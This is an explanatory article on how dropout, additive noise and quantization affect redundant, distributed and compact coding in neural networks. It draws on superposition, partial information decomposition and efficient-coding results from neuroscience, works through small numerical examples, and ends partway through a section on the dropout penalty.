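# How noise, dropout and limited precision shape redundancy in neural network representations

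## What it means for information to be redundant, distributed or compact

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of steps that each produce a list of numbers. Training adjusts the parameters that govern each step, and engineers don't choose where in the lists information is stored. A network that can tell French from English may store the language of a text in one number, in several numbers that each repeat it, or in a pattern across hundreds of numbers that means little until a later step combines them.

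Whether information is redundant, distributed or compact determines how well a network still works after it is disturbed or damaged. Engineers disturb networks on purpose, for example by switching parts off at random during training, adding noise, or storing numbers with less precision. Researchers remove parts of a trained network and see what stops working, to learn what those parts do. A network trained under such disturbances may also come to arrange its information in a way that makes them less harmful.

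### Units, layers and the residual stream

A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of trained weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list of numbers, called its activations. A unit, or neuron, is one position in that new list, so a layer of 512 units produces 512 activations for each input. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

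Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the negative of it.

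Transformers alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each head in an attention layer moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. The heads work in parallel and the layer adds their outputs, so removing one head removes one term from the sum. The hidden units of the MLP layers are what people usually mean by the neurons of a language model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each unit as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

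An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and a large model has dozens of these layers, so far more components write to the stream than it has dimensions. Two components can write the same information, and the stream then holds only their sum, which doesn't show what each one contributed.

### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually picture it as a direction. Think of a layer with *m* units as a space with *m* axes, in which each input lands at some point. On this picture the layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions:

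h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the value of a feature on this input and wᵢ is its direction. One unit carries the feature if the direction runs along a single axis, and several units carry it if the direction runs at an angle to the axes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this picture as a hypothesis about trained networks, where researchers have to estimate the directions because nobody knows them in advance.

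A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. The usual example, repeated in Anthropic (2023), is a unit in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions for any further features must overlap with others. Reading out one feature then also picks up some of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

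Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, with two features sharing a single unit. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the unit holds f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means feature 1 is on, −1 means feature 2 is on, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each feature is on independently with probability *p*, both are on with probability *p*², or one input in 400 when *p* = 0.05. At that value of *p*, a ReLU readout recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

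Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each align with their own unit, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, yet the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, including noise such as dropout, which can force a network to encode features redundantly. A unit may therefore respond to several features because the layer has more features than units, or because the layer encodes the same features more than once.

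In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how polysemantic units really are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence, and that architectural problems and weak tools made an early vision model look more tangled than networks generally are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what units contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one unit in a Llama model fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, which seems a strange mixture of inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

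Even if most units each have one readable job, a given fact may still depend on many of them. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one model more broadly by keeping only the most strongly active units in each layer on each token and setting the rest to zero. Keeping about 8 percent of the units in the parts of the model they tested held the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units a model needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as models grew, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. These results measure how many units a prediction uses, but they do not show whether those units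 repeat one another. A unit that is nearly inactive on a token can also be removed with little effect even if no other unit duplicates it.

### How many units carry a feature, and how many the network could lose

People often confuse these two questions, and a toy example shows how they differ. Suppose four units have to represent one bit, such as whether a text is in French, and half the texts are in French.

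In a copy code, all four units are 1 when the text is French and 0 when it is not. Any one unit is enough to tell whether the text is French, so the network could lose any three without losing that information.

A parity code can use four binary units to represent whether a text is French. Three units take random values, and the fourth is set so that the number of ones is odd for French text and even for any other text. The language can be determined with certainty from all four units, but one unit, or even three, gives no information about it, so losing any unit destroys the information.

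Both codes use four units, but the copy code can lose any three and the parity code can't lose any. Other codes fall in between. In one example, each unit takes one of four values. For French text, the units show four different values in random order, and for other text, they all show the same randomly chosen value. A single unit is uninformative, as in the parity code, but any two units differ if the text is French and match if it isn't, so the network could lose any two.

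In a distributed code, many units carry a feature, whether or not the network could do without any of them. All of these examples are distributed. In a redundant code, the same information is available from more than one unit or group of units. The copy code and the matching code are redundant, but parity is not. A compact code uses little or no capacity for repetition. Parity can be part of a compact code because four two-valued units can hold four bits, and the parity takes up only one, leaving room for three more. The copy code is not compact because it uses all four units for a single bit.

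Exact parity is a poor model of real networks, because a layer that takes weighted sums of its inputs cannot read a parity in one step. The rotated pair of features is more realistic. Unit 1 holds f₁ − f₂ and unit 2 holds f₁ + f₂ (up to a constant factor). Adding the two gives back f₁, and subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 gives back f₂, so in general the network needs both units. But suppose the features are never negative and are rarely on together. Unit 1 is then the same two-in-one code as before, and it gives both features by itself on nearly every input. Unit 2 alone shows that a feature is on, but not which one. So the number of units a network could lose depends on the inputs it receives and what the later layers can read, as well as on the directions of the features.

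### Mutual information and its parts

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the copy code, each unit has one bit of mutual information with the answer, and so do all four together. In the parity code, all four units together have one bit, but any three have zero.

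A single total for a group of units does not reveal how the group holds the information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the total into parts, and their method goes by the name of partial information decomposition. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y there are four parts. Redundant information, R, is available from either source. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from one source only. Synergistic information, S, is available only to someone who reads both sources together. Three equations tie the parts to mutual information, written I:

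I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

In COPY, X₁ and X₂ are both identical to Y, so each source alone gives one bit, and so does the pair. Subtracting R + U₁ = 1 from R + U₁ + U₂ + S = 1 leaves U₂ + S = 0, so U₂ and S are both zero if no part can be negative. The same step with the sources swapped shows that U₁ is also zero, so the whole bit is redundant.

XOR (exclusive or) is parity with two units, where Y is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither source alone gives any information about Y, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Together, the sources give one bit of information about Y, all of it synergistic.

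These cases have unique answers because they are extreme. In general, there are four unknowns and only three equations, so the equations alone don't determine the answer. Suppose Y consists of two independent bits and each source supplies a different one. The equations then require R = S but allow any value from zero to one. Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy gives R = 1 because the sources supply equal amounts of information about every outcome. Critics quickly objected that R should be zero because the two bits have nothing in common. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed approaches and report no consensus on which is best. No measure can have all the properties that people want, because some of them contradict one another.

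The choice of measure can change a result completely. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares measures on one small distribution. Several assign no unique information to either source, while others classify everything that each source supplies as unique. A claim that a treatment raised a network's redundancy by a certain amount is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure. With two sources, however, the difference R − S equals I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) under every definition that obeys the three equations.

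Larger groups of units add another difficulty, because the number of separate parts grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by replacing the individual parts with two averages computed directly from mutual information. These averages match the two questions about the four units fairly well.

The degree of redundancy, *r*, is the number of single units that can supply a typical piece of the information. To get it, add up what each unit gives alone and divide by what all the units give together. The degree of vulnerability, *v*, is the number of units on which a typical piece critically depends. To get that, add up what each unit contributes once all the others are known, and divide by the same total. For the four-unit codes the sums are short:

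| Code | One unit alone gives | r | v | Units the network could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 4 | 0 | any three |
| Parity | nothing | 0 | 4 | none |
| Matching values | nothing | 0 | 0 | any two |
| One unit holds the bit, three are irrelevant | 1 bit or nothing | 1 | 1 | the three irrelevant ones |

One number is not enough to describe a code. The matching code looks as safe as four copies if we judge it by *v*, even though its *r* suggests it is as synergistic as parity. We also can't tell from *v* = 0 how much damage a code can take, because *v* measures only the effect of losing one unit at a time.

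Averages can also hide a mixture of distributed and redundant information. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four units in which one pair holds a bit by XOR and the other pair holds a second bit in duplicate. The group scores *r* = 1 and *v* = 1, the same as a code in which every piece of information sits in a single unit. Both scores also describe what an ideal reader could recover, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and may fail to use a copy that survives.

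### The disturbances and the ablations

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. The dropout rate *p* is the probability that a unit is set to zero. The standard version multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average the same, so a rate of 0.5 doubles them. After training, dropout is normally turned off and all units are used.

Additive noise adds a random number, typically drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, to each activation, weight or input. Quantization stores weights or activations with few bits, for example four bits for sixteen possible levels, and rounds each value to the nearest level.

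An ablation removes or overwrites a component of a trained network to see what changes. Neuroscientists call the equivalent a lesion, and some machine learning papers use the same word. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, stress that a lesion differs from dropout because it comes after training, when the network can no longer adjust its weights to compensate. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple, but the component may almost never output zero, and then some of the damage comes from the unusual value. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the output at its usual level but removes its dependence on the current input. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. This value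 is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong input, so in a copy code the altered unit may contradict the other three.

Dropout, noise and rounding damage a representation in different ways. Dropout removes whole units and leaves the rest exact. Noise changes every unit somewhat, usually independently. Rounding erases fine distinctions, and because it changes identical values in the same way, an exact duplicate offers no protection against it. It would therefore be surprising if all three pushed training toward the same code. This raises the questions of which code each disturbance favors and how to interpret experiments that remove parts of a network, since a part whose removal makes no difference may have been unused or may have been duplicated elsewhere.

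## When noise makes redundancy the best code

Neuroscientists were studying which code suits a noisy system long before dropout was invented. Their theory, efficient coding, describes which code makes the best use of a sensory system's limited capacity. The eye, for example, has a limited number of nerve fibers to the brain, and each fiber can fire only so often.

The first version of the redundancy-reduction hypothesis did not account for noise. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays where one set of nerve cells passes signals to the next recode those signals to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He compared a relay to an editor who drops a story because it has already run elsewhere. Neighboring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so cells that each signaled the brightness of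 one point would mostly repeat their neighbors' signals.

Barlow defined redundancy as the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. This is broader than storing the same information in several units, because a code also wastes capacity when it uses some signals much more often than others. The first simplifying assumption he listed was that sensory pathways have no noise, in which case a second copy of a bit only wastes capacity.

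Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that he had put too much weight on compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibers, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has around a billion cells. The cortex can't create information about the image, so if the extra cells add capacity, redundancy has to rise. He also argued that compressed codes are bad for learning. An animal has to learn how often things happen, and it is hard to count how often something happens unless some cell responds to that thing and to little else. In one model he cites, counting a thousand different inputs reliably takes about a thousand cells, although ten on-off cells could give each input its own label. Barlow still treated noise as a separate problem and based his new case for redundancy on what the brain does with the information.

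### What noise changes

Noise is a more direct reason to keep some redundancy, because redundancy lets a receiver tell signal from noise (Atick, 1992, *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*). A reader can correct a misprint in an English sentence because the other letters predict the right one. In a perfectly compressed text, every misprint would produce another valid message, so the reader could not detect it.

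Whitening is the standard way to remove redundancy from images. An image is a sum of patterns ranging from broad gradations of light to fine detail, and the broad patterns vary far more from one image to the next. Whitening makes the outputs uncorrelated by rescaling the patterns to equal variance, so it amplifies fine detail the most. If the image already contains noise, whitening also amplifies the noise in the fine detail, where the signal is weakest.

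The theory in Atick and Redlich's *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing* (1990) reduces to Barlow's without noise but leads to very different strategies with it. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), they argue that the retina should whiten its input only as far as it can while still suppressing input noise. In bright light, the best filter mostly takes differences between neighboring points, which removes what the points have in common. In dim light, it averages them. Atick and Redlich report that their predicted filters agree with measured responses at all signal-to-noise ratios, so the eye seems to give up some compression when its input is noisier.

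### Reliable and unreliable cells

Noise can also arise in the nerve cells themselves. In *Optimal population coding by noisy spiking neurons*, Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010) studied small groups of model cells that are either firing or silent. An input pushes each cell toward one state, and a parameter β sets how reliably the cell follows it. With an input of strength 1 and no other influence, a cell ends up in the intended state 73 percent of the time when β is 0.5 and 98 percent of the time when β is 2. Couplings between pairs of cells make them more likely either to agree or to disagree. The researchers searched for the couplings that maximized the mutual information between inputs and responses.

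That information equals the overall variety of the responses minus the variety that remains when the input is fixed, which is due to noise. Couplings that make cells agree reduce both. When the cells are unreliable, the reduction in noise outweighs the lost variety, so the best couplings strengthen whatever correlation the inputs already have. When the cells are reliable but the inputs vary continuously, on-off cells can't transmit everything about the inputs, and the best couplings work against the input correlation so that the cells repeat each other less. If the inputs are also on or off, each reliable cell can transmit its own input completely, and the best coupling shrinks toward zero.

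The regimes switched gradually, around β = 1. In groups of ten cells with continuous inputs, the best couplings carried nearly twice as much information as no coupling when reliability was low, and about 10 percent more when it was high. A few of the ten unreliable cells were enough to recover most of the group's information, whereas reliable cells each carried about a tenth of their group's information.

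In these groups, all the cells helped protect the message. The group settled near one of several favored patterns, which remained recognizable if noise flipped a cell. Engineers often add a separate check digit instead, much like the parity unit in the four-unit codes. None of the best networks was synergistic. Tkačik and colleagues suggest that synergistic codes may be too vulnerable to noise, but they also note that couplings between pairs may be unable to produce such codes, so the result is only weak evidence that noise rules out synergy.

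### Which components to send, and how strongly

Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, worked out the best code when noise enters both before the units and inside them. In their model, the eye's optics blur an image, and sensory noise then corrupts it. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the result and adds its own noise. A linear decoder reconstructs the original image from the units' outputs, and the best weights minimize the mean squared error of that reconstruction. The model fixes each unit's signal-to-noise ratio at 10, enough for about 1.7 bits. Without a limit like this, larger weights could amplify the signal until the units' own noise no longer mattered.

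The best code first drops the patterns, or components, that are mostly noise. Sensory noise is equally strong in every component, but the signal gets weaker toward fine detail. The code therefore gives no weight to components finer than a cutoff, which lies roughly where the blurred signal falls below the sensory noise. This leaves the units more capacity for the remaining components.

The second step is to divide the available power among the remaining components. Whitening would give them all equal variance, but the best code only partly evens out their variances. With no sensory noise, it goes halfway on a logarithmic scale, which Doi and Lewicki call half-whitening. If one component starts with 10,000 times the variance of another, whitening reduces the ratio to 1 and half-whitening reduces it to about 100. The strong components therefore stay well above the units' own noise.

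Dropping components can leave a population with more units than components to send. In a two-unit version of the model, Doi and Lewicki found conditions in which both units should have identical weights. They call this a repetition code, and it is the copy code in a noisy setting. The two outputs differ only in their noise, so the decoder can average them.

The benefit can be large. Doi and Lewicki encoded images of 121 by 121 pixels with the sensory noise as strong as the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels). Before encoding, blur and noise produced an error equal to 73.0 percent of the image's variance. With one unit per pixel, the best code reduced the error to 31.4 percent, while whitening raised it to 82.0 percent.

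With one unit for every 16 pixels, the gap nearly closed, at 38.3 percent for the best code and 42.9 percent for whitening. Whitening did much better with fewer units because a small population can't represent fine detail, so the code had to drop the noisiest components, which it should have dropped anyway. Redundancy therefore helps when there are units to spare, but a compact code can be close to the best when units are scarce, even in a noisy system.

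The same pattern appears in the receptive fields, the patches of the image to which units respond. Doi and Lewicki compared signals 100 times and one tenth as strong as the sensory noise. At the center of the retina, where there is about one output cell per light sensor, the central part of a typical receptive field covered 780 percent more sensors with the weaker signal. Neighboring units' receptive fields overlapped heavily, so the units sent much of the same information. At the edge of the retina, where many sensors share each output cell, the increase was only 25 percent.

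The model determines how much power each component gets, but not which units carry it, because many different sets of weights achieve the same error. Doi and Lewicki obtained receptive fields like those in the retina only after adding a preference for short connections. Preferences for sparse weights or sparse activity produced different receptive fields. So calculating how strongly a population should represent a feature doesn't determine whether one unit or many should carry it.

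### A worked example with two units

Suppose two units encode the readings of two neighboring light sensors. Each reading has variance 2.5, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Their principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary, are the sum and the difference of the readings, each divided by √2. After this scaling, the sum has variance 4 and the difference has variance 1.

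Two linear units transmit the readings, and each adds independent noise of variance 1. There is no sensory noise. The units share a total signal power P equally, where power means the variance of the signal. Let s₁ be the power spent on the sum and s₂ the power spent on the difference, so that s₁ + s₂ = P. The best decoder then leaves a squared error of

4/(1 + s₁) + 1/(1 + s₂).

With no power at all, the error is the full variance of 5. A little power spent on the sum reduces the error at a rate of 4/(1 + s₁)², and the same power spent on the difference reduces it at a rate of 1/(1 + s₂)². At the start these rates are 4 and 1, so all the power should go to the sum. The rate for the sum falls to 1 when s₁ reaches 1, and only then is the difference worth sending. Beyond that point the two rates should stay equal, which gives

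s₁ = (2P + 1)/3 and s₂ = (P − 1)/3.

The sum moves both units in the same direction and the difference moves them in opposite directions, so the correlation between their signals is (s₁ − s₂)/P. The correlation is 1 for any P up to 1 and (P + 2)/(3P) above that. The last column of the table shows the error of a code that assigns equal power to both components, as whitening does.

| Total power P | Power on the sum | Power on the difference | Correlation between the units' signals | Squared error | Squared error with equal power |
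|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Up to P = 1, both units carry only the sum, which is a repetition code. As the power grows further relative to the noise, the correlation between the units falls toward 1/3. It matches the inputs' correlation of 0.6 at P = 2.5, so the best code is more redundant than the inputs below that power and less redundant above it. Some correlation remains even with almost no noise because the code only half-whitens the inputs. Above P = 1, the variances of the sum and difference, with noise included, stay in the ratio 2 to 1, the square root of the original 4 to 1.

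Both units send copies of the strong component because noise makes the weak one not worth sending and power is shared equally between the units. If only the total power were limited, one unit could send the strong component alone with the same error. Noise therefore favors redundant copies over a single strong unit only when each unit's signal strength is also limited.

### The same noise with a different objective

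The best code in this example changes if the goal is to maximize mutual information. With Gaussian inputs and noise, the units transmit ½ log₂(1 + s₁) + ½ log₂(1 + s₂) bits. This total doesn't depend on the variances 4 and 1, and it is largest when s₁ and s₂ are equal. The signals are then uncorrelated at every level of power or noise. At P = 4, the equal-power code transmits 1.58 bits, while the code with the smallest squared error transmits 1.50.

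*Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) derives the general formulas behind this contrast. Information depends on the proportional reduction in uncertainty, so halving a small uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one, whereas squared error depends on the absolute reduction and so gives priority to whatever varies most. In the paper's example, two independent quantities each have a standard deviation of 10. One encoder reduces the standard deviations to 1 and 10, and another reduces both to 5. The first encoder transmits more information, even though it conveys nothing about the second quantity, but the second encoder has about half the squared error.

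The formulas also cover objectives that penalize large errors more heavily. As power increases, the correlation in the two-unit example approaches 0 when the objective is information and 1/3 when it is squared error. It approaches 0.43 if the penalty grows with the fourth power of the error, and 0.6, the correlation between the inputs, if only the worst-known component matters.

Biology may not maximize information either. Laughlin's 1981 measurements of a visual cell in the blowfly have long been the classic evidence that it does. But Park and Pillow reanalyzed them and found that minimizing the average square root of the error predicted the cell's response better than maximizing information did, with a typical deviation of 0.015 instead of 0.051. An artificial network has a known objective, its training loss, but that loss is often neither of these two. Training a network to classify images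 shouldn't favor a high-variance component unless the component helps with classification.

Atick and Redlich also maximized information, as did Tkačik and colleagues, but both groups found that noise favors redundancy. The results differ because the noise and the units differ. A linear unit can amplify a weak component without amplifying the noise that comes later, so the weak component is as good a use of power as the strong one. This no longer works if the component is already noisy when it arrives, as in dim light, or if the units can only be on or off.

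### Noise before and after the units

In *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise in Neural Circuits?* (2016), Brinkman, Weber and colleagues studied how the location of noise affects whether two channels should cover the same range of stimuli or divide the range between them. In their model, both channels receive the same stimulus and convert it into a response with a limited range. Noise can enter before that conversion (upstream), during it, or after it (downstream).

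Whether two channels should overlap or split the stimuli between them depends largely on upstream noise. If the noise is strong and independent in each channel, they should overlap, because a decoder can reduce the error by averaging them. If the noise is weak, one channel is enough for any given stimulus, so the pair can cover a wider range by splitting. Strong upstream noise that both channels share also favors splitting, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared error.

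Brinkman and colleagues show that the strength and sharing of upstream noise affect the best code only by changing the correlation between the channels' total inputs. If the stimulus has variance 1, this correlation is 0.95 both for independent noise of variance 0.05 and for noise of variance 1 that has a correlation of 0.9 between the channels. The best code is therefore the same in both cases after a change of scale. Two channels that respond in the same direction should split only when the correlation between their inputs exceeds a threshold somewhere above 0.9, so complete overlap is the best code for such a pair in most of the model's conditions.

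Downstream noise instead makes the best responses steeper, so typical stimuli produce clearly different outputs, but it hardly changes how much the channels overlap. If both channels share the downstream noise, they should respond in opposite directions, because subtracting one from the other then cancels the noise and keeps the signal.

Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*, extended the question to larger groups. Each of their model cells starts firing when the stimulus crosses a threshold. With little noise, the best thresholds are all different. With enough noise, they are all the same, so the cells are copies of one another. At intermediate noise levels, three cells can do best when two share a threshold and the third has its own.

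At least in these models, noise that enters before a unit's nonlinear step produces copies much more readily than noise that enters after it. With input noise only, the thresholds merge once the noise passes a specific level. With output noise only, in the form of random spike counts, the best thresholds stay distinct at every finite noise level and merge only in the limit where the cells almost never fire.

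How the next stage reads the cells also matters. Röth and colleagues compared a readout that distinguishes which cell fired with one that receives only the total number of spikes. At intermediate output noise and almost no input noise, the first provided up to 40 percent more information. The copies appeared at lower noise levels when only the total was available, because adding the spikes together acts like another source of noise.

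These models have few cells and simple stimuli. The 2014 review *Information processing in living systems* says that completely mapping the best codes for complex stimuli and noisy, nonlinear systems remains a challenge. The models are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for how much redundancy to expect in a large network.

### How far averaging can go

Copies help because averaging cancels errors that differ between them. Suppose N units carry the same signal with the same amount of noise, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Averaging leaves the signal unchanged and multiplies the noise variance by (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Compared with a single unit, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of

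N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the noise is independent across units, its correlation ρ is 0 and averaging a hundred units cuts the noise variance by a factor of 100. If ρ is 0.1, averaging ten units cuts it by a factor of 5.3, a hundred by 9.2 and a thousand by 9.9. The factor can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Lecture slides from the University of Washington credit this limit to Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994). According to *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021), 0.1 is a typical correlation for cells in the retina and cortex, so the limit could apply to real brains. In an artificial network, averaging helps most with standard dropout, which affects each unit independently, and doesn't help with rounding when units are exact duplicates, because they all have the same rounding error.

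The formula assumes that all the units respond to the stimulus in the same way, and early work concluded from such calculations that correlated noise is harmful. If half of the hundred units respond in the opposite direction instead, with ρ still 0.1, subtracting one half's total response from the other's adds up the signal and cancels the shared noise. The improvement is then N/(1 − ρ), or 111, compared with 100 for independent noise, and it grows with N without limit.

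Units that respond in the same direction but with different strengths fall in between. Suppose one unit responds to the stimulus half as strongly as another, with equal noise in both. If the noise is independent, the pair's signal-to-noise ratio is 1.25 times that of the stronger unit alone. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the weaker unit adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.9, the pair's ratio is 1.84 times that of the stronger unit, because the weaker unit's response now mostly reflects the shared noise, which a decoder can subtract from the stronger unit's response. The title of *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) describes the same pattern.

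Information-limiting correlations are noise correlations that look the same as a change in the stimulus, and they limit how accurately a population can represent it. Suppose a population represents the angle of a line, and a disturbance in the eye tilts the image by one degree. Every cell then responds exactly as it would to a line at the new angle, so no decoder can detect the error. Noise that enters before the population often has this effect because it reaches all the cells. Grabska-Barwińska and Pillow analyze this kind of noise in *Optimal prior-dependent neural population codes under shared input noise*.

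Let J be the precision the population would have without the shared error, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the best estimate. A shared error with variance ε raises that variance from 1/J to 1/J + ε, so the precision can never exceed 1/ε. For example, if each cell contributes a precision of 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 100. A hundred cells reach a precision of 50, and ten thousand reach 99.

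If all the cells respond alike, a shared error of this size produces a correlation of only about 0.01 between any two of them, which would be easy to miss in a recording. This error still limits the precision of the whole population, whereas the correlation in the subtraction example was ten times larger and imposed no limit. The average correlation between units is therefore a poor guide to how much a network gains from storing the same information many times.

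## How dropout changes what training rewards

Dropout switches off each unit independently, and averaging works best on independent errors. But researchers introduced it to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) attributes overfitting partly to co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only alongside several specific other units. If training switches off a random half of the units on every example, those partners are rarely all present, so each unit has to be useful with many combinations of other units.

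In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compared the method to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes in every generation and so favors genes that work well with many others. They also compared it to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are probably a better way to cause havoc than one plot of fifty. If a plot needs all its members and each person fails to turn up half the time, at least one of the ten small groups is complete on 27 percent of attempts, while the group of fifty is complete about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

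The parity code fails if any unit is missing, like the big plot. Srivastava and colleagues considered copying a poor defense against this, for the same reason that it is a poor way to send messages over a noisy channel. They expected the units in a layer to keep learning different things. Whether they were right depends on what later layers can do with the copies and how much information the layer has to hold.

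### Why spreading a signal reduces the error

Suppose a later layer needs a signal of size 1, and *k* units each contribute 1/*k* of it. With dropout at rate *p*, each contribution is 0 with probability *p* and 1/(*k*(1 − *p*)) otherwise. Its average is still 1/*k*, but it now has a variance of λ/*k*², where

λ = *p*/(1 − *p*)

is the dropout rate divided by the keep rate, the probability that a unit survives. The units drop out independently, so their variances add up to λ/*k*.

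At a dropout rate of 0.5, λ is 1, and splitting a signal evenly across *k* units gives an added variance of 1/*k*. A single unit delivers either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Four units together deliver 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, most often 1, with a variance of 0.25. An even split gives the lowest variance because the variance is λ times the sum of the squared contributions. For two units, the variance is 0.82 if they split the signal 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.5 if they split it evenly.

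Under dropout, making a unit stronger doesn't help, because its noise grows in proportion. Doubling a unit's contribution also doubles the change when it is dropped, so the ratio of squared signal to variance stays at *k*/λ. With additive noise, one strong unit could do as well as several copies unless something limited each unit's strength. Dropout favors spreading the signal across units even without such a limit.

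The network can reduce the error further by weakening the signal. If the *k* units together contribute *s* instead of 1, the expected squared error is (1 − *s*)² + λ*s*²/*k*, which is smallest at *s* = *k*/(*k* + λ). At a dropout rate of 0.5, a single unit should contribute 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5. Four units should contribute 0.8 in total, which leaves an error of 0.2.

These figures assume that the later layer adds up what it receives. Suppose instead that the signal is always 0 or 1, each of four units holds a full copy, and the later layer caps the sum at 1, which takes two ReLU units. The result is wrong only if the signal is 1 and dropout removes all four copies. When the signal is 1, this happens 1 time in 16, for an error of about 0.06. Copies therefore reduce error more when the later layers are nonlinear.

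### The dropout penalty

For a linear network with one hidden layer, the same reasoning gives an exact formula, which *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) uses to work out what dropout favors. The network has *r* hidden units. Unit *i* computes a weighted sum vᵢ·x of the input x and adds that number times a vector uᵢ to the output. Because the network is linear, it multiplies x by a single matrix, M = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ. The target is also a fixed matrix times x, and the loss is the squared error.

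The output averaged over the random choices of which units to drop is the same as the output without dropout. The expected squared error is therefore the ordinary squared error plus the variance of the output. Because the units drop out independently, this variance is a sum with one term per unit, λ(vᵢ·x)²‖uᵢ‖², where ‖uᵢ‖ is the length of uᵢ.

The last step is to average over inputs. Mianjy and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that each has a mean square of 1, or E[xxᵀ] = I. The average of (vᵢ·x)² is then ‖vᵢ‖², and

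expected loss with dropout = ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖².

The penalty depends only on the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, which Mianjy and colleagues use as a measure of a unit's importance. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves both the importance and the penalty unchanged. One unit with an importance of 2 adds 4λ to the loss, while two units with an importance of 1 each add 2λ in total.

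### Equalization and the nuclear norm

For a given total importance, the sum of squares is smallest when all *r* units are equally important, and it then equals the squared total divided by *r*. A network can lower its penalty this way only if it can make its units more equal in importance without changing what it computes. Mianjy and colleagues proved that it always can in their setting. The main tool is a rotation of the hidden units, like the one that earlier turned two clean units into two polysemantic ones.

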